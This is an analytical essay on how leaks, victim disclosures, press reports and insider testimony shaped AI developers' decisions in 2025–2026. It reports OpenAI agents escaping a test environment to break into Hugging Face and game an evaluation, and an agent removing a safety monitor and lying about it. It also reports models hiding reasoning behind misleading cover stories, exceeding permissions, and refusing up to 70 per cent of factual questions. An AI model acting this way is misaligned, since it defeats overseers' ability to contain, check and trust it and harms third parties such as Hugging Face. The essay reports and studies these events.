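In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed its own plans. Its content management system made uploaded files public by default, which left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). They included two drafts of a blog post about an unreleased model, which one draft called Mythos and the other Capybara.

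Fortune broke the story, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers. This showed that the documents were real, but not that the model was far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities, as the drafts claimed. People tend to trust a document more when they think it was secret, but these drafts were promotional announcements that Anthropic was considering for publication.

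The drafts also warned that such models could outpace the people defending computer networks, and planned an unusually slow release, starting with a small group of customers. Anthropic then held Mythos back until June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's account that the company had been holding the model back since February, before the leak, which suggests that the leak did not cause the delay. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting.

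Competitors learned about Mythos earlier than Anthropic intended. It is unclear how they used the information. OpenAI had already finished the first stage of training a model code-named Spud, so the leak can't have prompted that project, although it could have affected the release date.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that somebody had attacked its systems a few days earlier. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* says OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken in to cheat on an evaluation.

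A victim is in a strong position to disclose because it has its own access records, doesn't need the developer's permission, and has customers who expect a warning. OpenAI identified its agents four days after the announcement by Hugging Face, the victim in this case, and the announcement may have prompted OpenAI to search its own records. If so, the disclosure worked by giving OpenAI information it lacked, without any threat of punishment and without spoiling a secret plan. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI would have found the agents anyway.

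On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published their own. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's "two models", because a developer can run many agents on one model, but they make the event sound much larger. METR also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. The outside reports are easier to believe because they added unflattering detail.

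For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, using rewards) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It announced the pause on 18 August, eight days before METR and Redwood published, so their reports can't have caused it. The break-in itself is a more likely cause, perhaps together with the embarrassment of news coverage. A developer that had discovered such an attack in private might also have paused, but outsiders would not have known there was a reason to.

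OpenAI also changed what it reports. According to Mother Jones, it said on 16 September that it would investigate and report cases of "misalignment", where a model acts against people's intentions. OpenAI's examples included models that had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

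The newspaper exposed a safety problem and the model never came out, but the article was reporting a postponement that OpenAI had probably already decided on. Three days earlier, the company had said that it was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round a restriction on internet access. The article may still have made the decision harder to reverse. OpenAI could have quietly reversed an unannounced postponement, but to revive GPT-6.1 Astra now, it would have to explain what had changed.

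To show that the article caused the decision, someone would need an internal record dated after the reporter first contacted OpenAI. Companies usually hear about a story before it is published, so even a decision announced that same day could be a response to the reporter's questions.

### Two dozen insiders

The largest disclosure by AI staff came on 24 November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said researchers had found the models difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests.

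The sources gave two main reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models wrote down less of their reasoning and sometimes gave a misleading "cover story". Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

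Two dozen sources are much better than one, but they are not fully independent, because colleagues see the same results and talk to each other. Their number also doesn't show how common the fear is. If the two companies had 8,000 employees between them, for example, 24 people would be 0.3 per cent, and a reporter could find that many supporters for almost any opinion. The sources' motives make them more credible. Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq only five days earlier, so any employee with shares stood to lose money if investors believed the story.

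Neither company called the account false. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. On 30 November, Amodei gave details in an essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that Amodei denied that any security incident had caused it.

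Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's new safety framework both came before the previous week's story, although the headline made them look like a response to it. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had published its framework on 18 November, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Staff may well have brought about both decisions by arguing inside the companies. Those who then went to Axios perhaps thought the decisions didn't go far enough.

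Anthropic first announced one measure after the Axios story. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as a small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human guidance. The measure was part of a long essay with five principles for legislation, and he is unlikely to have conceived the essay in six days. Nobody outside Anthropic can say when the company decided on the measure.

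### The political response to Axios

Politicians reacted within two days. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, quotes four senators. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen wanted Congress to act immediately, and Bernie Sanders wanted it to pause advanced AI development. Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear from the employees directly. Testimony to a congressional committee would help more than further anonymous quotations, because the committee can ask a witness which test she saw and then demand the record.

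All five belong to or caucus with the Democrats, who didn't control Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Democrats would have a new chance to set rules, perhaps with some Republican help, after taking over Congress the following year, but that President Trump objected to anything that might hinder the industry. Ten days is too short to judge the effect on legislation. Supporters of regulation can now cite the article, much as Americans who already favoured war could cite the Zimmermann telegram.

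The effect on investors is unclear too. In early trading on the day the article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time, but news about the chipmaker Nvidia had come out the day before. The shares rose about 7 per cent on 30 November, when the training delay made headlines, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. Neither movement is good evidence of how investors value caution.

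A second Axios story, on 25 November, described a view within Anthropic that people would inevitably surrender some of their autonomy to very capable AI. Amodei disputed this one, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he believed people should surrender their free will. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he didn't address his own earlier remarks, including one from February about wanting to hand some safety-critical decisions to AI. His reply is consistent with those remarks, since a person can want software to make certain decisions without wanting it to govern. A reported belief is easier to dispute than a reported delay, which has dates a company can confirm, because both sides can quote real statements about the belief and disagree about what they meant.

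### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed each other's weaknesses by agreement. In August 2025 OpenAI published tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic published tests of four OpenAI models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied too readily with requests for help with serious crimes. OpenAI found that certain attempts to bypass safeguards worked more often on the Claude models. The Claude models also refused up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of factual accuracy, to avoid making false statements.

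Anthropic's most believable finding was that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, because this went against Anthropic's interests. Anthropic also admitted that its testing set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks that used external tools. A hostile discloser would have left out both statements. Each company knew that the other was about to publish, which gave both a reason to be fair but also a reason to go easy on each other.

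The exchange gave readers results from both companies, which a single leak can't do. There is little sign that it changed either company's behaviour. OpenAI was already replacing the models Anthropic had criticised, having released GPT-5 earlier that month. Both companies also stressed that the tests were artificial. A company that agrees to an exchange can keep its most sensitive models out of it, whereas the staff who spoke to Axios described models that outsiders could not use.

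### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* showing how well successive models predicted text at the end of pretraining. Developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. He acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

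The measure is called log-perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the model gave the token that really came next a probability of p_i, then over a text of N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N).

A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it typically gave the right token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 per cent, and a recent model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent. These percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual choice. Pachocki expects further major capabilities, though he doesn't know which, between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50 per cent.

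He proposed that developers agree not to exceed a certain score, combined with other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that different companies' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does.

In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, so the logarithms add up to −760 for both. If OpenAI's system splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 0.76. If the other company's system splits it into 1,300, that company's model scores 0.58 and appears to have gone far past the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem. But OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which other companies don't have. If OpenAI shared the code, a competitor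 could train a model on it and get a better score without any general improvement.

Perplexity also leaves out what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. The chart also includes a GPT-6.2, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't seem to have ended the series.

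According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to the proposal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other laboratories. Competitors mainly raised technical objections. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different laboratories' scores weren't directly comparable. Pachocki had not set a first limit or a date, so competitors had no definite terms to accept.

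### Calls to slow down

The figures were part of a wider exchange between the heads of the laboratories. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued for slower development. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the general direction. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, proposing that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside each company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost from Axios, observed that eleven weeks of these statements had produced no new laws.

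The promise to admit outside evaluators is the best evidence that one company's openness can influence another. Anthropic promised in September to give them access like an employee's, and OpenAI then did the same. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither has fully kept the promise, because real access would expose valuable trade secrets. This matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, where restraint depends on how soon each firm can see what the other is doing. OpenAI can also influence Anthropic. According to InfoQ, Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to his second essay that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and use of models since the summer.

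Companies have been less ready to copy each other's delays. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases came after Amodei's first essay but before OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's second essay, so they show only that the September appeal didn't stop Google. Anthropic didn't stop either, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November.

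Anthropic's six-week delay could even encourage a competitor. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival that was two months behind now knows it may be only two weeks behind. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of a decisive race, both sides have the most reason to cut safety in that situation. No evidence has emerged that any company reacted this way.

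Critics mostly attacked the laboratories' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed cost of compliance and small ones can't. Commenters quoted by InfoQ thought Anthropic and OpenAI wanted protection from Google, open models and China. Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, the danger could still be real.

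Tech Trenches makes the more useful objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it begins. The prospectus partly answers this, and Tech Trenches accepts that something probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A false statement in an essay carries much less, so what a developer tells investors is better evidence of whether it is really slowing down than what its chief executive posts online.

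In October 2026 someone leaked a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. That looks like a retreat under criticism, and exposure can change a draft bill because it is easy to rewrite. But Anthropic may have offered to override state laws only as a bargaining concession, so the essay could equally describe what it had wanted all along.

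### The cases side by side

| What the company had kept private | Who revealed it | Confirmed or disputed | What changed, and when | Already decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Vox, May 2024 | OpenAI confirmed the provision; Altman denied knowing of it | OpenAI released former staff within a week | Partly: OpenAI said it was already rewriting the forms |
| Weaknesses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Each other, by agreement, August 2025 | Both published, with caveats | No clear change | GPT-5 was already out |
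| Claude Mythos | Anthropic, by accident, March 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the model | Anthropic held the model back until June | Yes, since February |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood published reports | OpenAI announced a two-week training pause on 18 August | Probably not |
| The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The Wall Street Journal, September 2026 | OpenAI had announced a wider pause days earlier | OpenAI dropped the October release | Probably |
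| Fears about unreleased models | Insiders, through Axios, 24 November 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the delays; neither company denied the account | Senators called for action within two days; Anthropic announced a 14-day wait on 30 November | Training delay: yes, by 26 October. 14-day wait: unknown |
| OpenAI's pretraining figures | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | Rivals questioned whether scores are comparable | No rival had published figures by late November | Does not apply |

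A "yes" in the last column doesn't prove that exposure was irrelevant. A company that employs many worried people can expect some of them to talk, and may act early so that it has an answer ready. Anthropic had already delayed training, so it could tell Axios about the delay. If developers behave like this, the risk of leaks changes more decisions than the leaks themselves do, and comparing dates will miss most of the effect. Internal records would help show whether managers feared a leak or the model itself, because they would write about newspapers and regulators in the first case and test results in the second.

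### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

Employees who report a danger now have some protection in California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting. A danger is catastrophic if it could lead to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, but are protected even if they turn out to be wrong. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.

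SB 53 applies only to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices something alarming may not be covered. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people inside the company, but not to the press, so the sources who spoke to Axios could not rely on it.

From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends an existing directive on whistleblowers to breaches of the Act. The directive also covers contractors and former workers, and an employer that punishes someone who has reported a breach has to prove that it had another reason. In some circumstances it protects people who go to the press, for example if they told the authorities and nobody took proper action in time, or if the public faces an imminent danger. But the directive is about breaches of the law, and an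 employee who fears that next year's models will be uncontrollable may not be able to name a rule that her company has broken. An employee in San Francisco would probably get little help from European law.

Congress could weaken California's whistleblower protection. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. The final wording would determine whether the override covers the whistleblower provisions.

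Both laws mainly direct people to authorities that can ask for evidence. This reduces the problem of hostile leakers, since an investigator who has the test records doesn't need to guess at the employee's motives. But it also means the public finds out later, and if the authority does nothing, the employee may still have to choose between staying silent and going public.

### Whether punishing candour teaches silence

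Developers sometimes object that critics punish the companies that admit their problems. OpenAI disclosed its agents' misbehaviour and its training figures, and many replies were hostile. A competitor could conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. The worry has some basis, because Meta's lawyers screened its safety research after the 2021 leak.

Some argue that criticising companies harshly for reporting their own incidents encourages silence. The usual reply is that companies report little unless they expect someone else to expose them. These claims can both be true, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $50 million in bad publicity and lost business, and that hiding it costs $200 million if somebody later exposes it. The developer then expects to lose less by reporting if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent.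 If harsher criticism raises the cost of reporting to $100 million, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. The harsher criticism therefore gives a developer that puts the chance between 25 and 50 per cent a reason to stay silent. But a developer that sees a 20 per cent chance would lose less by hiding the incident in both cases, and one that sees a 60 per cent chance would lose less by reporting it in both.

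A developer's incentive to report a failure depends on the chance of exposure and on how much harsher the penalty is for hiding the failure than for announcing it. Critics who want more reporting should be noticeably harder on a company that hid a failure than on one that announced it, though they needn't pretend that the failure was harmless.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 so far fits the reply better than the objection. It reported more after the Hugging Face affair. According to The Vanguard USA, it disclosed in October that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Mowshowitz also finds that the risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain facts that embarrass the companies. But the companies choose most of what they report. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, and most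 of the results were not public.

The calculation leaves out the option of not running a test. Harsher penalties for hiding results make that option more attractive unless the law requires the test. Even if it does, a company may do only what the law demands. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it, and he worries that developers could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much.

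The Hugging Face attack became public because the agents' victim was a company with its own records and reasons to disclose the attack. When a model misbehaves inside a developer's test environment, there is no outside victim, so only the developer's staff can report it unless the developer has given an outside evaluator access. California law protects only some of those staff.
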